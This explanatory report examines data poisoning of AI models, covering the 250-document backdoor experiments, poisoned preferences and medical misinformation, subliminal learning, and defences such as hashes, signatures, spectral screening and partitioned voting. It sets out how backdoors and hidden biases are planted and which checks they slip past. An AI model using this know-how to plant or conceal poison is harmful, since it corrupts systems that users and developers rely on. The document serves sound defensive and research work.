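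Changing a belief is different because clean data covers the same ground. Imagine a model that simply learns frequencies. If k poisoned examples teach one response to a cue and m clean examples teach another, the model gives the attacker's response with probability

k / (k + m)

For an invented trigger, m is zero and the answer is 1, however large the training set. For a question such as which of two car makers is better, there might be 2,250 clean documents that favour the other answer, so 250 poisoned documents give 250 / 2,500, or 10%. If the training set doubles and brings in another 2,250 such clean documents, the figure falls to about 5%. The formula is only a sketch, because real models generalise between examples, and it can't explain why a small number of poisoned documents sometimes has no effect at all. It does show that clean documents on the same subject dilute a false belief,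 while the rest of the training set has little effect.

Making a model worse at everything is the hardest attack, because almost every clean example trains the model to do something the attacker wants it to get wrong. The overall poison rate is the natural measure for this kind of attack.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). At each size, the team trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per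 parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. For a 13-billion-parameter model, that is about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text for their size. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data, they used 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models at each count from different random starts.

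Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attacker wanted a model that produces gibberish when the trigger appears but otherwise writes normally. This backdoor is of limited use to a criminal, but researchers can measure it as soon as the first stage of training ends. To test whether a trigger made a model obey harmful requests, they would have needed to train it further, because a model at this stage has not yet learned to refuse any.

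The team had each model continue texts it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each successive token is, so it is low for sensible prose and very high for random characters. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training for every size of model, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The threshold for this backdoor and this way of training therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents.

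The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the rate in the largest model was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

In the 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens. The poisoned share of the tokens fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well.

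In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned examples mixed in at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poison rate.

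The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into one batch. The researchers suspect that the model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so crowding the examples into a few steps wastes some of them. In the extreme case, where whole batches of 1,024 were poisoned, a strong backdoor took four batches, or about 4,100 examples. So even within this paper, the figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of mixing the data.

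Fine-tuning took fewer poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the German-switching backdoor and training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate above 80%. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest set, the number needed went from 20 at the highest learning rate they tried to 90 at the lowest. This fits the idea that each poisoned example pushes the model slightly and the pushes add up, since a higher learning rate makes each push larger.

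They also taught an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the training set and β is the poison count. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same points, as the researchers warn, so nobody should use this one to predict what happens with a billion examples. Within the range they tested, though, a hundredfold increase in data bought the defender almost nothing.

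### What happens when training continues

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the attack success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but not in a simple way, as one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two by the end. A likely reason backdoors weaken is that no weight is used only for the trigger, so ordinary learning gradually disturbs the planted behaviour.

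The same clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, some models also switched language for phrases that only resembled the trigger, and a tester might come across one of those phrases. Further training on clean text soon corrected these mistaken switches, while the response to the real trigger declined only slowly. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version.

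Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but the researchers chose them knowing that the planted behaviour was a switch into German. A real developer without that knowledge would have to include suitable examples by luck, or because they were covering that kind of behaviour for other reasons.

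Earlier studies disagree on whether backdoors survive later training. The team cites experiments by Yiming Zhang and others in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived two common kinds of later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly disappeared. It also cites work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training, more often in larger models, but Hubinger's group had planted them after the first stage of training. None of these experiments put a few hundred poisoned documents into a large model's first training set and then took the model through everything a commercial developer would do to it.

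### Preferences and medical claims

When an attacker wants to change a model's opinion, the clean training data already contains plenty of text about the subject. Graf and colleagues, whose estimates for web comments appeared earlier, also trained models to test whether comment-like text would have any effect. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

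The test recorded which of two versions of the same answer, with the names swapped, the model rated as more likely. An unbiased model would favour the attacker's side about half the time. The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time, and poisoning raised this to 63.7% at the lowest rate and 71.5% at the highest. A question about the two companies was enough to produce this result without a trigger.

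The models then went through instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests, on data that contained no poison. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the attacker's side (7.4 of 18.6 percentage points), and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0 points. At the lower poison rates, that model kept around a fifth of a smaller shift. When the poison was formatted as ordinary prose, with no labels marking question and answer, its effect on the largest model vanished after instruction tuning.

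Graf and colleagues held the poison rate fixed, so their larger models, which were trained on more text, were also trained on more poison. Their results therefore don't necessarily contradict the 250-document finding on whether size protects a model. The table converts some of their rates into poisoned tokens, using their figure of about 40 training tokens per parameter, and pairs models trained on similar amounts of poison.

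| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2,840,000 | 17.6 |

The match is good in the first and last pairs and loose in the middle one. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but before instruction tuning, the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the shift better than the poisoning rate does, even for an opinion. This is a little surprising because the amount of clean text about these companies should also grow with the training set. Perhaps even the largest of these sets contained few direct comparisons, or the attacker's wording was so repetitive that the models learned it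 as a phrase. At the lowest rate, the largest model was trained on roughly 10,000 insertions of 40 texts.

Souly and colleagues measured their 72 models before any instruction tuning, whereas the falling retention concerns a later stage. Before instruction tuning, Graf and colleagues' large models were at least as badly affected as the small ones. When Souly and colleagues did add later training aimed at the planted behaviour, most of the effect disappeared. Neither team has shown what the other's attack would do under its own conditions. A preference between car makers may also fade in later training for reasons that don't apply to a backdoor, because the ordinary questions in instruction tuning resemble questions about companies but not a nonsense trigger.

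Medicine is a more worrying case than car brands. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues trained models on The Pile, a large public text collection, and mixed in false medical articles written by another language model. Generating 50,000 articles, 5,000 for each targeted term, cost less than 100 dollars. The team trained one baseline and six poisoned models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The lower rate is about 157 million poisoned tokens, several hundred times as many as in the 250 documents. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. To judge the harm, reviewers read hundreds of passages the models wrote from simple openings, such as the name of a condition followed by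 "treatment" or "risks".

The most often quoted result comes from a much smaller dose. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. The review doesn't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. At about 600 tokens per article, 0.001% is 520 or 1,750 articles, depending on which of the two training lengths applies. The review calls the prompts adversarial, but the openings listed in the study's supplement are ones any patient might type.

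The unchanged benchmark scores are unsurprising, because the medical examination questions in the tests cover all of medicine and the false articles covered only a few terms. Some terms also had much less clean text to contradict the false articles. In The Pile, depression, stroke and blood pressure come up very often, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest medical terms. By the reasoning above, the same number of false articles should do more damage to what a model has learned about an obscure drug than about blood pressure.

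### General loss of quality

Halder and colleagues ask how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting ordinary text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each poisoned one with a clean twin that had the same design and the same training schedule. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

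In the experiments, the damage Δ followed an approximate power law in the poison rate ε: Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where C and a are fitted to the results. Halving the poison rate cuts the damage to a quarter if a is 2, but only to half if a is 1. Standard smooth models of learning predict an exponent of 2, because a small shift away from the best clean weights does very little damage, and the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponent was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

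To explain this, they solved a much simpler model exactly. In it, each example carries information about a single feature, a few examples have very large values, and the learner caps the influence of extreme examples at the level that works best. If each feature has only a few clean examples, as with an obscure drug, one poisoned example can overwhelm them, and the damage depends on how many features are hit. If each feature has a great many, as with blood pressure, the poison is spread thinly across all the features. For one typical setting of the model, a hundredfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage about tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

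The theory doesn't predict whether a backdoor will work. The poisoned texts in the language-model experiments did contain triggers, followed by gibberish or French, but the power law describes only the models' performance on clean text. The poison rates were also higher than in studies of backdoors, and Halder and colleagues caution that the law may not hold at very low rates. Nobody can therefore use it to work out whether 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. The exact results also apply only to the simplified model, and extending them to real language models requires assumptions that the team leaves for later work to establish.

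### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

In the experiments, an attacker with 250 documents could make language models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a chosen trigger. The models were tested at the end of their first stage of training. News coverage and social media have turned this finding into a general claim that 250 documents can corrupt any AI model, which the experiments do not support.

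The planted behaviour was very simple. Souly and colleagues list more complex behaviours as an open question, such as a backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions only in certain circumstances. Such a behaviour may need more examples, or longer ones. Also, 250 documents of this kind would not make a chatbot worse for its ordinary users, because they would never type the trigger.

The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The flat trend from 600 million parameters upwards is a reason to expect the attack to keep working just above 13 billion. But the trend covers only a 20-fold range, and many developers now train on much more text per parameter than the experiments did. More clean text gives a backdoor more time to fade, particularly if the poisoned documents come early in training.

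The documents in the experiment also reached the training set whole, which an attacker can't count on. They averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the kind of comment that Graf and colleagues studied has fewer than 40 words. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens, it would take more than 8,000 such comments to match 250 documents, but if it depends on how many separate times the model encounters the trigger, 250 comments might be enough. No one seems to have tested which matters, though the answer greatly affects how much work the attack takes.

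In other respects the claim is too weak. The researchers used random gibberish and did not search for the most effective wording, and poisoning a model during fine-tuning took fewer than 100 examples. A developer who treated 250 as a safety limit and accepted a fine-tuning set with 200 suspicious examples would have badly misread the result.

### Counts and rates in an assessment

An assessor worried about backdoors should ask how many examples an outsider could get into the training set, because a large amount of clean data offers little protection. Suppose a supplier guarantees that 99.9% of its fine-tuning examples are sound. That allows 10 bad examples in a set of 10,000 but 100 in a set of 100,000, which is more than it took to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo. The larger set is riskier even though the percentage is the same, so a contract or acceptance test should limit the number of bad examples.

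For a targeted error, the useful figure is the share of relevant examples that are poisoned. If the disaster agency trains its classifier on 20,000 buildings and 40 of them are in one district, 30 false labels in that district are only 0.15% of the training set but 75% of the district's examples. The overall rate would hide this problem, and is the right figure only for general degradation, where every clean example helps offset the poisoned ones.

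None of the thresholds above transfers directly to the agency's classifier, which classifies pictures and has its own learning rate and base model. The agency could measure its own threshold by adding a harmless coloured mark to 10, 30, 100 and 300 pictures in separate private copies of its training set, giving those pictures the wrong label, retraining on each copy and checking when the classifier starts to respond to the mark. An attacker with a better trigger might need fewer pictures, so the agency should treat the result as a rough guide and leave a wide margin below it. It can then compare the result with how many pictures an attacker could poison through each source. If 100 pictures are enough to create the backdoor and one volunteer account can relabel 200 buildings in a week without review, the agency has to limit or check those edits before training, even if the map holds millions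 of buildings.

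## Checking data and base models before accepting them

The disaster agency can refuse a dataset or a base model far more easily than it can clean a model after training, so it should do as much checking as possible before the files enter its systems. A sensible order is to check that each file is the one its supplier released, then find out where the contents came from, and then screen them for poisoning. The first check takes minutes, and screening a dataset is wasted effort if somebody can still replace it afterwards.

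These checks should happen on an isolated computer. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, so loading a malicious model may infect the machine. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a supply-chain risk guide signed by agencies in eight countries, recommends quarantining outside data and choosing model formats that hold only weights.

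### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that can detect deliberate tampering. The usual one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number. Changing one pixel in an image file changes about half of the bits in its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning, in which an attacker takes over a web address on a published list of pictures, for example by buying its domain, and serves a different picture from it. The maintainer hashes each picture when collecting it and publishes the hashes with the list. A developer's download tool later hashes whatever each address returns. An altered picture will have a different hash, so the tool discards it.

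Hashes protect a dataset only if somebody checks them. Two older collections of face pictures, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues studied them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. If a maintainer adds hashes years after collecting the pictures, and computes them from a fresh download, any poisoned pictures introduced in the meantime will pass the check.

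Websites also resize, crop and re-encode their pictures for harmless reasons, and each of these edits completely changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had original copies of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the right code. The agency avoids this problem with its imagery vendor, which delivers the files themselves, so a mismatch means the files were damaged in transfer or tampered with.

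An intruder who replaces a model file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature lets the agency detect such a replacement. The supplier keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the supplier hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature fits the file, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one. The agency has to get the public key through a separate channel, or from a certificate authority that vouches for it, because the intruder could otherwise replace the key as well.

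A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key approved exactly this file. It doesn't show that the contents are true or were clean when the supplier signed them. If the volunteer map contains false damage labels when its publisher signs it, the signature will still pass every later check. A signature also can't reveal that someone has stolen the key.

### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the site copies it, because the official copy contains the poisoned version. The defence is to require a bad edit to survive longer before it can enter the copy. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for Wikipedia to do this.

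Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article's turn will come. They put the average time to catch vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

The more thorough option is to hold each copy for a while, apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, and then release it. On the English Wikipedia, volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave only about a tenth of them in the copy. Only trusted moderators' corrections should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate material.

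Both methods are weaker for articles that few people watch, and against an attacker with enough accounts to keep restoring an edit. Neither catches a change that looks correct to a human reader. Developers can act without waiting for Wikipedia to adopt these methods, because the edit history is public. They can take a month-old snapshot and remove any edits that volunteers have since reversed.

Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sources instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. This check would also discard rare material, such as pictures of damaged buildings in a remote district, which may come from only one source.

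### Records of origin

The agency can use a provenance record to learn what happened to a file before the supplier signed it. For a dataset, the record should list the sources, the collection dates, the people or programs that labelled and filtered the data, and every later change. An AI bill of materials is a similar record for a whole system. It lists the base model, datasets and software, ideally with the exact version and a hash for each.

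Somebody could falsify such a record afterwards, so it needs protection too. Joint guidance on AI data security from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand recommends a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Whoever changes the data signs the change. A common way to build such a database is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that altering an old entry breaks every link after it. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the guidance recommends aborting the run and auditing the data.

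Even a perfect ledger contains only what people chose to enter, and a bill of materials that omits a supplier looks the same as a complete one. A bill of materials may be most useful after an incident, because the agency can look up which of its models used a poisoned dataset.

Adoption of hashes and bills of materials was patchy by 2026. Six image lists added hashes after the warning from Carlini and colleagues: CC3M, CC12M and four from LAION. CycloneDX is a machine-readable format for bills of materials, and the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's guide tells organisations to require a bill or equivalent documents. However, the guide describes AI-specific bills as still emerging and fuller tracking of a dataset's history as under development. Only about 8% of the applications that Ma and colleagues collected directly mentioned their datasets, so most builders probably couldn't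 complete a bill of materials today.

The data-security guidance also suggests having suppliers formally certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this much weaker, because a supplier that has never checked can sign honestly. The agency would learn more by asking which tests the supplier ran and what the results were.

### Screening the contents

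The checks described so far will not detect poison that was in the data from the start, so the agency also has to examine the data itself. The table lists the usual methods.

| Check | How it works | What it can catch | When it misses poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Compares hashes, or runs of words that two texts share | The same text or picture inserted many times | The attacker rewords each copy, or puts one comment on many different pages |
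| Outliers | Measures how far each example lies from the rest | Random characters, strange pictures | The poison reads or looks natural, or is common enough to seem normal |
| Word frequencies | Compares word counts with a trusted set | Invented trigger words | The trigger is an ordinary word, or there is no trigger |
| Label disagreement | Trains on part of the data and compares predictions with the labels on the rest | Scattered false labels | The labels are correct, or the false ones are consistent with each other |
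| Activation clustering | Splits the model's internal representations of each class into two groups | A compact group of triggered examples | The poisoned examples are very few, or overlap with clean ones |
| Spectral signatures | Scores examples along the direction in which their representations vary most | Triggered examples that lie far from the rest | The poison is a small share of its class, or lies close to clean examples |

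Duplicate filters and label checks can both miss poisoned data. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through a filter for duplicate documents, the filter made no difference to how many survived, because the pages around the comments differed. The poisoned pictures that Guo and colleagues made had correct captions, so a label check would find no errors. A label check could also miss the 30 false labels among the 40 buildings in one district, if the trial model learned from some of those labels that damaged houses there count as sound.

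Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, work on a different principle. A model can respond to a trigger only if it represents the trigger internally, so poisoned examples may stand out inside the model even when they look normal from outside. The agency would train a trial classifier on the suspect pictures. Just before it computes its four scores, the classifier turns each picture into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, the picture's representation. The agency would then

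1. collect the representations of all training pictures with the same label, such as "none";
2. compute their average, m, and subtract it from each;
3. find the direction, v, along which the results vary most;
4. give each picture with representation r the score ((r − m) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction;
5. remove the pictures with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train again from the beginning.

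Suppose 100 pictures are labelled "none", but five of them show destroyed houses with the trigger. Along the direction v, the clean pictures lie around 0 and the poisoned ones around 20, so the average is 1. A typical clean picture scores about (0 − 1)² = 1 and a poisoned one about (20 − 1)² = 361. If the clean pictures have a standard deviation of 2 along v, hardly any of them will score above 50.

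The weak point is finding the direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and lies at a distance d from the clean pictures, the poison adds

ε × (1 − ε) × d²

to the variance in that direction. The agency can count on the test if this exceeds the variance of the clean pictures in the direction where they vary most. In the example it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 400 = 19, well above the clean variance of 4. At a poison rate of 0.1% it falls to 0.4, and the test may pick out some harmless difference instead, such as sunlight, although the poisoned pictures are as far away as before. The test is therefore weakest where a backdoor is most worrying, when a fixed number of poisoned examples sits in a very large dataset. The agency also has to guess how many pictures to remove, and if it guesses high it will lose unusual but genuine ones.

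Screening can still stop the simpler attacks. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that word counts and a language model acting as a judge blocked standard poisoning, but a subtler hidden bias survived all 11 data checks they tried, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. Two features of the experiment made the poison harder for those last two tests to find. Unless the researchers specified otherwise, the datasets were entirely poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The representations that the tests examined also came from a general-purpose language model that had never learned the planted behaviour. The agency should not conclude from these results that spectral signatures fail in the setting Tran's group designed them for.

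### Rewriting text before training

Having a language model rewrite web pages before training can remove some poison without anyone having to find it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed nearly all gibberish but kept about two-thirds of slanted claims. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and tried four attacks with about 260 to 310 poisoned documents each.

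In the attack meant to unlock harmful answers, rewriting the documents usually removed the trigger but left the harmful answers in 70% of them. The data is still poisoned, though losing the trigger may help testers, because a model that gives harmful answers without one is easier to catch.

A model with instructions to check facts might do better than a paraphraser, but it would need a trusted source to check them against. Graf and colleagues suggest simpler measures based on where text came from. Developers could remove readers' comments or filter them separately, give lower scores to pages that accept comments without an account, and compare copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added text.

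### Subliminal learning

Content screening relies on harmful data containing something harmful to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), such training data shows little or no trace of the preference to a human reader or a language model acting as a judge.

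The agency would face this risk if it fine-tuned a model on captions or reports that another model had written. The audit by Adhikesaven and colleagues showed that such data is common.

In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when the student started from the same base model as the teacher. According to Draganov and colleagues, it fell almost to zero when GPT-4o produced the data and the student was Qwen, a model from another company. One hypothesis is that models with the same starting weights share accidental links between words and numbers, so training the student to favour certain numbers also makes it favour a certain animal.

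*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning occurs under narrower conditions. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. In two open models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard instruction that precedes each conversation. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same instruction as in training and 12.9% with no instruction.

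Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile, but they could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud's group had found it most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) also reports that several conditions must hold, but says they are often easy to meet. The most important are a misaligned teacher (one that doesn't behave as people want), a sufficiently flexible subject and compatible model families. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that handle pictures, and more data from the teacher made it stronger. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, and their hidden bias did cross between model families. So using a base model different from the one that generated the data gives some protection, but the agency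 shouldn't rely on it.

Knowing the source of the data also improves screening. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared suspect text with clean reference text to identify the topic of a hidden bias. Their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had generated the data and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It is therefore worth asking for a provenance record that names the generating model, even if the data looks harmless.

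### What official guidance asks for

People easily confuse the two main government guides, partly because one of them has two editions. The data-security guidance came out in May 2025, dated the 23rd in Australia. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the supply-chain guide alone, on 16 October 2025. Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed a revised edition in March 2026, according to the change log for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reported the announcement on 5 March, and the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre gives 6 March as its publication date.

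The data-security guidance goes into more detail about datasets, covering hashes for each item in a web list, signed revisions, the append-only ledger, certificates from suppliers and the removal of anomalies before training. The supply-chain guide also covers models, software and hardware. Its 2026 edition added quarantine and testing for outside data, as well as performance tests for models, which it warns are worthless if the reference data is also poisoned. It also recommends that organisations keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved.

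The data-security guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest this may not work against a backdoor, since 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in the largest training set as in the smallest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) stated that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The 2026 edition replaced that figure with "several organisations", which is safer wording for a survey result about attacks that are hard to detect.

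A common objection to such advice is that nobody can screen everything at web scale. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's data-security guidance largely agrees, calling the filtering of data for large models "a best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until better trust infrastructure exists. Taken strictly, that would also rule out base models trained on such data, leaving the agency very few to choose from.

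The arithmetic of sampling shows where the objection holds. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and reviewers check n at random, the chance that their sample contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned example, reviewers have to check a random sample of about 3 / p examples, where p is the fraction poisoned. If 20 of the agency's 20,000 labelled buildings are poisoned, they have to check about 3,000, which two people could do in a week at 300 each per day. If one web document in a million is poisoned, they have to read about three million. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise poison when they see it. The web is too large for the agency to expect clean pre-training data from anyone, but it should still check its own fine-tuning set, where fewer than 100 bad examples may be enough for a backdoor.

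### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out some of these checks. The agency's classifier may well count as high-risk if its grades decide which households receive relief money, because the Act lists deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use.

Article 10, on data governance, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must consider how they collected the data, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what gaps or biases it may have. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. The article doesn't mention poisoning, but a provider that doesn't know where its labels came from would struggle to comply.

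Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components, as well as attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a particular hash, signature or screening test, so the provider has to justify its choice.

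Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). An agency in the EU that is now signing a multi-year contract for imagery or labels should include the Article 10 questions in it, because the agency may need the supplier's answers before the contract ends.

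## Training against poison and testing the finished model

Some poisoned examples will get past any screening, and a base model may contain a backdoor that its makers don't know about. If the disaster agency trains its own classifier, it can use training methods that limit the effect of a few bad examples. If someone else trained the model, the agency can retrain it on clean data or test it for hidden behaviour, but neither gives the same certainty.

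### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method with a mathematical guarantee. The agency divides its training set into, say, 50 non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote on every new picture. A poisoned example sits in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote.

This works only if the part an example goes into depends on that example alone. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. If the agency instead assigned pictures to the parts in rotation, one extra picture at the front would move every later picture into a different part and could change all 50 classifiers. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.

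Suppose that a classifiers vote for the winning grade and b vote for the runner-up. Adding or removing one training example changes at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After r such changes the lead is still at least a − b − 2r, so the winner is safe as long as

r ≤ (a − b) / 2

If the vote is 38 to 8, with the other four votes going elsewhere, poisoning 30 / 2 = 15 parts could switch enough votes to produce a tie at 23 each. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the limit is 15 poisoned parts if the winner comes first in that order and 14 if it doesn't.

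An attacker who puts a thousand bad examples into one part still changes only one vote. But an attacker who knows the splitting rule can place one example in each part, so the guarantee covers at most 15 added examples. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another.

The agency sees only the vote from the data it has, which may already contain poison. But the argument works in both directions. If the observed vote is 38 to 8, removing up to 14 poisoned examples would not change the answer. The argument also covers backdoors. If an attacker poisoned ten examples to make a coloured tarpaulin mean "no damage", at most ten classifiers would respond to the tarpaulin.

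The guarantee is stronger if the agency trusts its pictures and doubts only the labels. Each classifier can then learn general visual features from all the pictures while using only the labels from its own part of the data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and for a set of 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many changes the method could withstand while guaranteeing the right answer on half of the test pictures.

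| Dataset | What the attacker may change | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures and labels | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Pictures and labels | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
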